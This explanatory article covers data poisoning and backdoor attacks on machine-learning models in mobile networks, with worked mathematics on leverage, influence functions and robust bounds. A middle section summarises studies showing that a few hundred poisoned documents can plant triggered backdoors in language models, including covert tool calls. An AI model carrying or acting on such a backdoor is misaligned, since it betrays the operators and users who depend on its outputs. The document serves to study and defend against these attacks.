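# Data poisoning of machine-learning models in communication networks: what a small, hidden share of bad training data can do

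## How networks learn from their own measurements, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some of the records the model learns from, or adds new ones, so that the trained model makes more mistakes or gives the answers the attacker wants. The first known example, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), came from network security in 2006. Researchers generated suspicious-looking traffic containing false patterns, which misled a program that wrote detection signatures for internet worms.

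Besides security, mobile operators now use learned models to sort traffic by type, forecast how busy a cell will be and decide how much radio capacity each group of users gets. These models learn from measurements that phones, base stations and third-party software help produce. How much harm a few false measurements can do depends on what happens between the measurement and the decision.

### From a phone's measurement to a network's action

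A phone measures how strongly it receives the signals of the cells around it and sends the readings to its base station. The base station adds other figures, such as the share of its physical resource blocks (PRBs) in use. A PRB is the unit in which a base station allocates radio capacity; a channel 10 MHz wide has 50 of them. The base station then summarises the readings over a time window for each user, cell or "slice" (a portion of the network that serves one kind of traffic). The results are key performance indicators (KPIs), such as throughput, error rate and number of connected users. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this data, uses the near-synonym "key performance measurement" (KPM).

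Much of the research on poisoning in mobile networks concerns O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network). A traditional base station comes from a single vendor, which also controls the interfaces between its parts. O-RAN splits the base station into components with open interfaces, so equipment and software from different suppliers can work together. Five large operators, including AT&T and Deutsche Telekom, founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018.

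The most relevant part of O-RAN here is the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform that runs control applications. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, whose control loops take longer than a second. An xApp subscribes to the KPIs it needs, and the base station sends them periodically or when some condition is met. Statistics that cover longer periods travel over a separate management interface and are used mostly by rApps.

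The network also stores these reports and trains models on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. A data lake holds the raw reports. A data host extracts what a given model needs, validates it and builds a dataset. A training host trains and tests the model, a catalogue stores it, and a serving host runs it on live data. An application then acts on the model's output. The O-RAN specifications require an offline training phase before deployment, so that a half-trained model does not cause outages (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025, *How to Poison an xApp*). A false record can therefore sit in storage for weeks before any model learns from it.

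Load forecasting shows how a model's predictions lead to changes in the network. Mayhoub and colleagues describe an energy-saving rApp in which a neural network predicts each cell's PRB use and number of users, and the rApp switches cells off and on to match. Another system, validated on a Vodafone dataset, also steers users away from a cell before switching it off. If the forecast is too low, a cell is switched off while people need it, and if it is too high, an unneeded cell stays on and wastes electricity.

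In traffic steering, the action is a handover. The model is used to find the best cell for each phone so that every user gets acceptable quality, and its main inputs include the signal readings described earlier. Each action also changes the next round of measurements. For example, a sleeping cell reports no load while its neighbours report more, and both measurements go back into the data lake.

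New services and new kinds of encryption change what ordinary network traffic looks like, and Mayhoub and colleagues note that models trained on old traces get worse quickly. Operators usually respond by retraining on recent data, which gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data each time. NIST describes this risk in industrial control systems, where operators retrain attack detectors to keep up with gradual changes in the plant.

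Some systems never pool their training data. In federated learning, each participant, such as a base station, keeps its own records, trains a copy of the model on them and sends only the model update to a server, which combines the updates into one shared model. This keeps the records private, but it also means that whoever runs the server cannot check them for signs of tampering.

### Three kinds of model

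A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. One xApp in the survey by Mayhoub and colleagues uses 17 KPIs to sort a user's traffic into one of four types, such as broadband or machine-to-machine. To learn this, it needs a label, or correct answer, for each training record.

A forecaster predicts a number, such as the next hour's PRB use. It needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the measurement that came next.

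A reinforcement-learning controller learns from the consequences of its actions. The state is the input it receives, the action is what it does, and the reward is a score for how well things went afterwards. Training pushes the controller towards actions that bring a high total reward over time, so it should learn to avoid actions with a small immediate benefit and bad after-effects. In *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), the state is eight KPIs over the last 20 time steps, 160 numbers in all. The action is a deliberately simple choice between maintaining service and degrading it, and the reward is the change in service quality, minus a penalty for the harmful choice. Lacava and colleagues use a more realistic controller, which divides up to 50 PRBs among three slices by picking from 21 possible allocations. Its reward is higher the closer each slice comes to getting the PRBs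 it requested. Neither controller uses labels, but somebody who can falsify the reward can teach it that a bad action is a good one.

### Poisoning and run-time manipulation

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Run-time manipulation, which NIST calls evasion, leaves the trained model unchanged. The attacker instead alters the live inputs so that a sound model gives a wrong answer. The model works properly again once the false inputs stop, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until somebody retrains or replaces it.

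The networking literature often uses "poisoning" both for corrupting training data and for falsifying a model's inputs at run time. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes its attacks, which all happen at run time, as "data poisoning via inference data access". *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) presents a "KPM poisoning detector" that checks live reports before the control xApps use them. Mayhoub and colleagues also apply "KPM poisoning" to false reports in a live control loop, although a few lines later they clearly separate training-data poisoning from evasion. A good result for a "poisoning detector" may therefore have no bearing on training data, and the only way to know is to check which data the detector examined. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *The energetic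 cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* by calling the run-time kind "input manipulation".

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can also tamper with its model update and leave its data alone. NIST calls this model poisoning. The boundary between model poisoning and data poisoning is not always sharp. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), for example, describes its method as model poisoning using fake traffic.

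Poisoning attacks also differ in purpose. A degradation attack aims to raise the model's error across ordinary inputs, for example by making load forecasts less accurate or causing a classifier to confuse more traffic. A backdoor attack leaves ordinary behaviour alone but ties a pattern in the input, the trigger, to an output the attacker chooses. The model learns this link during training and gives that output only when the trigger is present. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen output. NIST points out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the live inputs, because the attacker must plant the trigger and later present it. This is partly why the terminology is confusing. Uddin and colleagues use "KPI poisoning operator" to mean the distortion that creates the trigger,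 even though the attacker applies it to live KPIs as well as training data.

(There is also targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.)

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker can change the labels. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (2023) describes a label-changing attack. The researchers found the source port most common in the malicious traffic and marked every packet from that port as benign in one participant's data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can influence the records but not their labels. This is often more realistic, because the labels may come from a separate process that the attacker does not control, such as an antivirus scanner. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) studies backdoors in traffic classifiers under this restriction. According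 to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than label-changing ones.

The distinction works well for classifiers but poorly for forecasting models. A forecasting model's label is a later measurement, so anyone who can falsify a cell's load reports can falsify both the inputs and the labels.

### A small fraction of what?

Papers on poisoning nearly always state what share of the data the attacker controls. The number means little without its unit. Imagine a dataset from 100 cells, each of which stores one record every 15 minutes for 30 days. That makes 2,880 records for each cell and 288,000 altogether. Here are four attacks that could each go by the name of "one per cent":

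| One per cent of | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|
| Records, all in one cell | Every record from that cell for the month, and nothing anywhere else |
| Records, spread evenly | About 29 records in each of the 100 cells |
| Time steps | All 100 cells at once, for about seven hours in total |
| Participants in federated learning | Everything one base station holds, and the update it sends |

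Each row has roughly 2,900 altered records, but the attacks are very different. If the operator trains a separate forecaster for each cell, the attack in the top row controls the whole training set of one model and none of the data for the other 99. If the operator trains a single model for the whole network, the same records make up 1% of the training data.

The share of poisoned data is also harder to define for models that read a window of past values. Suppose a forecaster takes the last 20 records as its input, and the attacker alters 29 of a cell's 2,880 records, or about 1%. If the altered records are scattered at random, about 18% of the training windows contain at least one of them. If they are consecutive, less than 2% do.

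The size of each alteration is separate from the poisoned fraction. An attacker who controls one of 100 cells could raise its reported load by two percentage points or by fifty. The poisoned fraction is the same in both cases, but the average load over all the cells rises by 0.02 points in the first and by 0.5 points in the second. It also matters how many KPIs the attacker alters in each record and whether the reward changes with them.

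Published experiments differ in these ways. Lacava and colleagues count observations. Their dataset has about 35.5 million, each covering one phone for a quarter of a second, so 1% of the dataset would equal about 25 hours of reports from one phone. Uddin and colleagues use more than one unit in the same paper. In one of their attacks, the attacker poisons every step of about half the training episodes (an episode is one run of consecutive steps), which is not a small fraction. In another, the attacker poisons only a set share of individual steps. Losada and colleagues write about cellular networks but test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and poison between 5% and 40% of it. Photographs have no cells or time order, so most of the ambiguity in the table cannot arise there, and the percentages don't carry over directly to network data.

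### What "stealthy" can mean

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and an attack can be stealthy in one of them and obvious in another.

An attacker can hide poisoned data by making each record look normal by itself. Lacava and colleagues tried two sets of altered KPIs. One set used negative numbers for quantities that cannot be negative, such as throughput, and they expected anyone who looked to notice. The other kept every value within its usual range to get past anomaly detectors. Judging by their description of the dataset, however, neither of the in-range values occurs in the clean data, so checking against a simple list of previously seen values would catch them, even though a range check would not.

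"Hidden" can also mean that the averages, spread and correlations between KPIs look about normal across the whole dataset, which is harder for the attacker to achieve. The relabelled packets in the intrusion-detection example are all genuine, and none of them looks odd alone. But if anybody could compare the participants' data, they might find a single participant labelling as harmless what all the others label as malicious.

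Poisoning can also be hidden in the sense that the trained model scores normally on clean test data. Backdoors aim for this. Uddin and colleagues define a backdoored controller as one that acts like a good controller in every state that ordinary operation produces, so no test without the trigger could expose it, however long the test ran. Degradation attacks are harder to hide because they aim to make the model worse, and NIST says that standard performance metrics usually reveal them. That holds only if the test data are clean, which is not guaranteed when a network draws them from the same data lake as its training data. An average can also hide damage to a single cell. If poisoning adds 20 percentage points to the forecast error in one cell out of 100, the mean error across the network rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

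## Mathematical results on how far a few samples can move a model

The simplest thing that poisoned records can distort is an average. Let *P* be the distribution of clean records, *Q* the distribution of the records the attacker supplies, and *e* the poisoned fraction, counted in records. The training data then follow the mixture

(1 − e)P + eQ

Statisticians call this Huber's contamination model. The attacker can choose any *Q*, and whoever trains the model cannot tell which records come from *Q*. If the mean of *P* is *m* and the mean of *Q* is *q*, the mean of the mixture is (1 − e)m + eq, or m + e(q − m), so poisoning shifts the mean by *e* times the difference between the two means.

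Suppose cells use 40% of their PRBs on average, and an attacker makes a random 1% of the records report 100%. The average rises to 40.6%, which is the most that poisoning a random 1% can achieve, because PRB use can't exceed 100%. If a measurement has no upper limit, one false record can move the average as far as the attacker likes.

### Leverage and influence

In most models, the positions of false records matter as much as their number. One example is the line *y* = *bx*, fitted by least squares, where *x* could be how far a cell's user count is above or below normal and *y* how far its traffic is. The fitted slope *b* is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², with both sums taken across all points.

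For 990 clean points with a slope of 2 and a mean squared *x* of 1, the sum of x² is 990 and the sum of xy is 1,980. Ten false points at x = 4, y = −4 (many more users than normal, much less traffic) each add 16 to the first sum and take 16 from the second, so the slope becomes 1,820 / 1,150, or about 1.58. Ten false points at x = 1, y = −1 instead give 1,970 / 1,000, or 1.97. Both attacks control 1% of the records and put their points on the same wrong line, y = −x, but the distant points move the slope about 14 times as far.

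The difference comes from leverage. In this model, a point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all the points, and the fitted slope is the average of each point's y/x, weighted by leverage. The ten points at x = 4 are 1% of the data but have 13.9% of the leverage, so the slope is 86.1% of 2 plus 13.9% of −1, which is 1.58. An attacker restricted to x = 1 would need 160 points to do the same damage. Leverage depends only on *x*, so an operator can calculate it without knowing whether *y* is true, but genuine rare events, such as a full stadium, also have high leverage.

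Most models have no formula as simple as this one. The influence function gives an approximation for them, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from robust statistics into machine learning. Let θ be the model's fitted parameters and *n* the number of training records. The gradient *g* lists how fast the loss (the penalty for error) on the false record changes with each parameter. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training records. It measures how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters leave their best values. Adding *m* copies of the false record changes θ by approximately

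−(m/n) H⁻¹ g

which is the formula in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), multiplied by the weight of the added records. A record has a large influence if the current model predicts it badly and the other records barely constrain the parameters it affects.

For the line, with a loss of ½(y − bx)², the gradient is −x(y − bx) and *H* is the mean squared *x*, which is 1. At x = 1, y = −1, the gradient is 3 and the formula predicts a slope of 1.97, which is correct. At x = 4, y = −4, the gradient is 48 and the formula predicts 1.52, but the true slope is 1.58. The formula overestimates the change because it keeps *H* at its clean value, while ten points at x = 4 raise *H* by 15%. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the most damaging records. Koh and Liang found it still useful for neural networks, where its assumptions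 fail, and used it to build poisoned images that look the same as the originals.

### Poisoning as a problem inside a problem

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to predict how the model will turn out after training. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

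- Outer level: the attacker chooses a set of false records *T* that makes the error of the trained model on fresh clean data as large as possible. *T* may contain at most a fixed number of records, and every one must come from a permitted set *C*.
- Inner level: the operator trains on the clean records and *T* together, and gets the model with the lowest total loss on them.

The permitted set represents the limits on the data, such as PRB use between 0 and 100%. For a backdoor, only the attacker's goal in the outer level changes.

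The inner level makes the problem hard because seeing the effect of any change to *T* requires retraining the model, so attackers use shortcuts. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists two-level optimisation and influence-based methods among the main families of attack.

This is also why a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compares methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with three false images for every 100 clean ones. An earlier method lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 2.8 percentage points, while the paper's own method lowered it by 23. The model and the amount of poison were the same, so the earlier method did less damage because it solved the outer problem badly.

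### Error that no training method can remove

Better training can limit the damage, but some error remains whatever the method. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction *e* of the training data, and there are two possible clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, such that the probability of any event differs between them by at most e/(1 − e). The attacker can then choose poisoned data that produces exactly the same mixture from either distribution, so no algorithm can tell which one was clean, however many records it gets. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this argument to derive a general lower bound on error.

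For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, the unavoidable error is small. With a single measurement of known standard deviation and 1% of the records poisoned, two bell curves whose means are 0.025 standard deviations apart can be confused, so any estimate of the mean must be off by about 0.013 standard deviations in at least one of the two cases. The median achieves this minimum, since 1% of false records can move it by at most about 0.013 standard deviations. The same records can move the ordinary mean by any amount. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives the general result that the unavoidable error for a Gaussian mean grows in proportion to the poisoned fraction *e* in any number of dimensions.

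Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by poisoning. If a fraction *e* of *n* records is poisoned, the squared error in estimating the mean of *p* measurements is at least of the order of *p*/*n* or *e*², whichever is larger. Only the first term shrinks as the number of records grows. With one measurement and 1% of records poisoned, the two terms are equal at 10,000 records (ignoring constant factors), and collecting more helps little unless the poisoned fraction falls.

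The total shift an attacker can cause grows with the number of inputs. Shifting the medians of 160 independent inputs by 0.013 standard deviations each moves the full set of medians a Euclidean distance of 0.16 standard deviations. Newer estimators avoid most of this growth. But all these results assume independent records and clean data with a distribution of known shape, while network measurements are usually skewed and correlated over time.

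### Which datasets resist degradation attacks

Suya and colleagues asked why the same attacks ruin some classifiers and barely affect others. They first solved the two-level problem exactly for a simple case with one input and two equally common classes, both Gaussian with the same spread. The classifier is a threshold that minimises the hinge loss, which penalises wrong and barely right answers. The theorem also assumes unlimited clean data and a permitted range that is wide enough and roughly centred on the data.

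The best attack then places poisoned samples only at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label at each end. It either moves the threshold or, with enough poisoned samples, reverses the classifier. When the class means are four standard deviations apart, the classifier's error is 2.3% without poisoning and 97.7% when reversed. Greater separation increases the reversed classifier's error but also makes reversal harder.

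For linear classifiers with more inputs, Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit under weaker assumptions. The data can have any distribution, and the loss has to be convex and never lower for a worse answer. The error after the best possible attack is then at most

(loss of the clean model on clean data) + ε × (largest loss a permitted record could cause)

where ε is the number of false records per clean record. The reason is simple. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model can't have a higher total than the clean model would have on the same data. If the clean loss is 0.02 and no permitted record can cause a loss above 3, then a 3% attack cannot push the error above 11%. If a permitted record can cause a loss of 11, the limit is 35%.

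Their tests on real data fit this picture. They ran the best known attacks on a linear classifier, with three false records per 100 clean ones:

| Dataset | Error without poison | Added error | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
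| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last row is the most worrying for an operator. The model made almost no errors on clean data but was the easiest to ruin, so a good test score doesn't imply resistance to poisoning. However, the table shows only a correlation over a handful of datasets, and Adult fits it only when the two ratios exclude records that the clean model misclassifies.

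The theorem also gives a reason for range checks on KPIs, since a smaller permitted set lowers the limit, but it doesn't establish how much they help in practice. The attack on the Enron data raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without a filter to remove outlying records, and still raised it from 3.2% to 28.8% with one.

### How much poison it takes to reach a chosen model

Lu and colleagues started from the other end. They fixed the bad model that the attacker wants and asked what poisoned fraction would make training produce it. Training settles where the gradients of all the records cancel out. If g(P) is the average gradient of the clean records at the chosen model, and g(Q) that of the poisoned ones, the attacker needs

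(1 − e) g(P) + e g(Q) = 0

In least-squares regression with no limits on the inputs or the answers, an attacker can move the slope to any chosen value, however small the poisoned fraction. In the earlier example, an attacker who wants a slope of 0 has to cancel a sum of 1,980, which takes one record at *x* = 1, *y* = −1,980. But if *x* and *y* must both stay between −4 and 4, each false record can cancel at most 16, so the attacker needs 124 of them, or 11% of the enlarged dataset. Load-forecasting models often minimise squared error, so their protection comes mainly from the limits on what a record can contain.

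Logistic regression has a threshold even without such limits. Its loss flattens for records that the model classifies correctly with confidence, so an extreme record adds almost nothing. In the relevant direction, no record can contribute more than about 0.28 towards cancelling the effect of the clean records. If the clean records push against the chosen model with strength *s* in that direction, the attacker needs at least 3.6*s* false records per clean record. For linear classifiers with two classes, this condition is necessary and sufficient if the attacker may use any records. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues prove only that a similar condition is necessary.

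Under the theorem, a high threshold rules out only one particular bad model at small poisoned fractions, and many other bad models remain within reach. One of their bad models for MNIST had an accuracy 71 percentage points below the clean model, and they estimated that reaching it would take 115 false images per 100 clean ones. (The lower bound they can prove for ten classes is about a quarter of that.) Yet aiming at this model with only three false images per 100 clean ones lowered accuracy by 23 points, and ten per 100 lowered it by 64. Restricting the false images to the normal range of pixel values reduced these drops to 11 and 27 points.

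(Splitting the training data among many separate models gives another kind of guarantee, which covers individual predictions.)

### Why a backdoor needs less data

A degradation attack has to outweigh the clean records that contradict it, but few clean records contradict a backdoor, because it sets the model's behaviour in a region of the input space with almost no clean data.

Adding a second input, *z*, to the line from the earlier example shows this. The prediction is now bx + cz, and *z* is zero in every clean record, so the clean data provide no information about *c*. A single false record with x = 0, z = 1 and y = 10 sets *c* to 10 and leaves *b* at 2. Predictions on clean inputs don't change, but anyone who can later set *z* to 1 can add 10 to the prediction.

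*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one false record is enough to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier or linear regression model. For a fixed penalty on large parameters, how extreme that record must be doesn't depend on the number of clean records. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance in the direction of the false record, the best poisoned model and the best clean model give identical answers on all clean inputs.

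Peinemann and colleagues prove that one record can still be enough when the clean data do vary in that direction. But the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a record that meets the guarantee may be implausibly large. On real datasets, including several tables of numbers, much weaker records worked every time. The proof for neural networks assumes wide layers and an attacker who knows the architecture and the training method. They deliberately did not consider whether an operator could detect the false record.

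An operator can easily deal with an input that is always zero by dropping it before training. Attackers can also use combinations of values that rarely occur. For example, PRB use and throughput usually rise and fall together, so low PRB use with high throughput is unusual even if each value is ordinary. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, for linear models trained with squared loss, a backdoor works best in the direction in which the clean data vary least. They assume Gaussian classes, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a number of inputs that grows in proportion to the number of records.

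They also found that stronger triggers in the training data can weaken the attack if the trigger used later has a fixed strength. The two-input example behaves the same way. Suppose *z* varies slightly in the clean data, with standard deviation *s* and no effect on *y*, and an attacker adds ten false records at x = 0, z = a and y = 10. The fitted *c* is then 100a / (990s² + 10a²), which peaks when *a* is about ten times *s*. Beyond that, *c* falls because a smaller value is enough to fit the false records. The peak is about 0.5/s, so halving *s* doubles it.

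An attacker can make up for a smaller poisoned fraction with a stronger trigger, and vice versa. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this trade-off for two Gaussian classes and a trigger of the same strength in training and in use. In a linear model, a poisoned fraction *e* tilts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to *e* times the trigger strength *a*. The trigger also moves an input a distance *a* along the tilt, so the total effect grows as *ea*². A model that learns its own features can learn to detect the trigger, and the effect then grows as *ea*⁴. For the same effect with 100 times fewer poisoned records, an attacker needs a trigger ten times stronger against a linear model but only 3.2 times stronger against a feature-learning model.

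In both kinds of model the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to e², so it is tiny when *e* is small. Seddik and Seddik derived the result for a single artificial neuron already pointed at the trigger, and tested it at poisoned fractions from 1% to 36% of one class. Its use for much smaller fractions is an extrapolation. (Their text states that triggers are cheaper in directions where the data vary a lot. Their own formula implies the opposite, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues.)

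The model also needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that a backdoor can exist only if the model class can memorise additional, irrelevant sets of inputs on top of the correct classifier. This condition is easy to meet. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 97% to 100% on simple image classifiers such as logistic regression and random forests. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, though the attacks poisoned up to 20% of the training data.

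### Fraction or count?

In the two-input example, doubling the clean data doubles the number of false records an attacker needs to move the slope *b* by the same amount, but not the number needed to change *c*. With 1,980 clean points, ten false points at x = 4 lower *b* only to 1.78, and it takes 20 to lower it to 1.58 as before, so the fraction of false records matters. Because *z* is always zero in the clean data, one false record is enough to change *c* regardless of the amount of clean data, so only the count matters there.

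The best-known evidence that the count of poisoned samples matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of large language models by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Each contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

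The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The team got similar results in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely increases as the dataset gets larger.

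Even for language models, the number of poisoned examples needed can differ from 250, depending on the training settings and when the model sees the examples. In the same study, changing the learning rate (the size of each update during training) changed the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple behaviours.

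Later work has found very different counts:

- *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor made the model call software tools covertly. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were 49% of the data. The count predicted success and the fraction didn't.
- In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for reliable success, and one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.
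- Complicated triggers need more examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that required up to ten separate strings to appear together. With ten strings, most training runs failed to learn the backdoor from 10,000 examples.

There is also evidence that the effect depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) makes a model bring up a chosen subject more often. With 40% of the dataset poisoned, it worked as well with 5,000 examples as with 10,000. General degradation of language models also depends on the fraction, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits this relationship with a power law. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a small language model preferred the attacker's favoured answer without a trigger. That rate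 rose by 3 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%.

Most of these results fit the two-input example. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to stop the backdoor. Clean data does counteract an attack on ordinary behaviour, across all inputs, so the effect of such an attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. This is an interpretation that nobody has proved for language models.

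The training procedure also matters. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples for an attack to work. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) supports the idea that updates matter, since doubling the clean data neutralised its attack when every update used the whole dataset, but not when each update used a small random batch.

A related conjecture, from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), is that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean records to get a prediction right, even the best defence can tolerate no more than roughly *N/n* poisoned records in a dataset of *N*. If *n* is 100, the limit is about 1% of the dataset. The limit here is a fraction because a defence can use additional clean data in ways that ordinary training does not.

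### Why 250 documents may mean little for a network model

The models that operators use to forecast load or classify traffic are often tiny by comparison and learn from short rows of numbers. The choice of unit is also a problem, because it changes how large an attack appears. In the earlier example of 100 cells, 250 records would be 0.09% of the whole network's data but 8.7% of one cell's. With a forecaster that reads 20 past values, 13 well-spaced false records could affect 250 training windows.

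The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were also long, about 1,680 tokens on average, and an attacker can easily invent a string that occurs nowhere else in the training text. A record of 17 KPIs leaves much less room for a unique trigger. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study with insurance data, notes that tables have few columns and that their values must be realistic, which makes it difficult to confine a trigger to the cases the attacker chooses. If the trigger looks like an ordinary busy hour, clean records of busy hours will contradict the poisoned ones, so the poisoned fraction of the data matters again.

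Larger language models also learn more from each example, which may help to cancel out the effect of the extra clean data. A network model that stays the same size while its operator collects more records doesn't become more sensitive to each example in this way. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data with the model size fixed. But operators often fit small models to the whole dataset at once, by least squares for example, which is closer to the procedure in which *Pick Your Poison* found that extra clean data did help against poisoning.

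Small models do not necessarily need more than 250 false records, since the linear model with an unused input needed only one. The number for a real network model depends on how much of its input space the clean data fill, how extreme a record can be without being rejected, and how the operator trains the model, so it has to be measured in experiments on traffic classifiers and radio controllers.

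## Calculations of how a biased prediction becomes a bad network decision

A wrong forecast costs an operator nothing until somebody, or some program, acts on it. Decision loss measures the cost of that action. If *c* is the true state of the network, *ĉ* the prediction, and x(ĉ) the action that would be best if the prediction were right, then

decision loss = (true cost of x(ĉ)) − (true cost of x(c))

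Operations researchers call this regret, and *DFF* (2025) credits the formula to Elmachtoub and Grigas.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) explain in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* why a large prediction error can have zero decision loss in problems with linear objectives and constraints. The possible predictions fall into regions, and every prediction in a region leads to the same action. A prediction in the same region as the true value therefore causes no decision loss, however inaccurate it is. Close to a boundary, a small change in the prediction can switch the action and make the loss jump.

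Other decisions change smoothly with the forecast, so every error changes the action a little. Capacity planning is an example.

### Capacity

Suppose demand on a cell follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. If the operator sets capacity at the forecast's 90th percentile, 112.8, the chance of overload is 10%. If poisoning makes the forecast too low by 5 units (5% of mean demand), capacity falls to 107.8 and the chance of overload more than doubles, to about 22%.

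To calculate the decision loss, suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and a unit of unserved demand costs 10. Expected cost is then lowest when capacity equals the 90th percentile of demand, because at that point one more unit would cost 1 and have a 10% chance of saving 10. These prices are invented, but operators do prefer spare capacity to breaking their service agreements, according to *Multivariate, Multi-step, and Spatiotemporal Traffic Prediction for NextG Network Slicing* (2023).

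| Forecast error | Capacity | Chance of overload | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112.8 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 too low | 111.8 | 12% | 0.09 |
| 5 too low | 107.8 | 22% | 2.7 |
| 10 too low | 102.8 | 39% | 12.7 |
| 5 too high | 117.8 | 4% | 1.8 |

A bias of 5 units costs about 29 times as much as a bias of 1. Near the capacity with the lowest total cost, the savings on equipment almost offset the cost of the extra overloads, so small biases cost the operator very little. Even the loss of 2.7 is only about 2% of the operator's total cost, although customers get twice as many overloads.

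The amount of poisoned data needed to cause a 5-unit bias depends on how the operator calculates capacity. If the operator adds a fixed margin of 12.8 to the mean of past records, an attacker can cause that bias by setting a random 5% of the records to zero. If the operator also estimates the spread from those records, the same attack instead raises capacity to about 126, because the zeros make demand look much more variable. If the operator uses the 90th percentile of the records, capacity under the same attack is 112.5, which is almost correct. To lower that percentile to 107.8, the attacker has to falsify 11.7% of the records, all from busy periods, though none has to change by more than 5 units.

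### Delay

In the simplest queueing model, packets arrive at random at one link, which sends them one at a time, and the time to send each packet also varies at random. The mean delay, including the sending time, is

1 / (sending rate − arrival rate)

A link that can send 1,000 packets a second and receives 900 has a utilisation of 0.90 and a mean delay of 10 milliseconds. At 950 packets a second, the utilisation is 0.95 and the delay doubles to 20 milliseconds.

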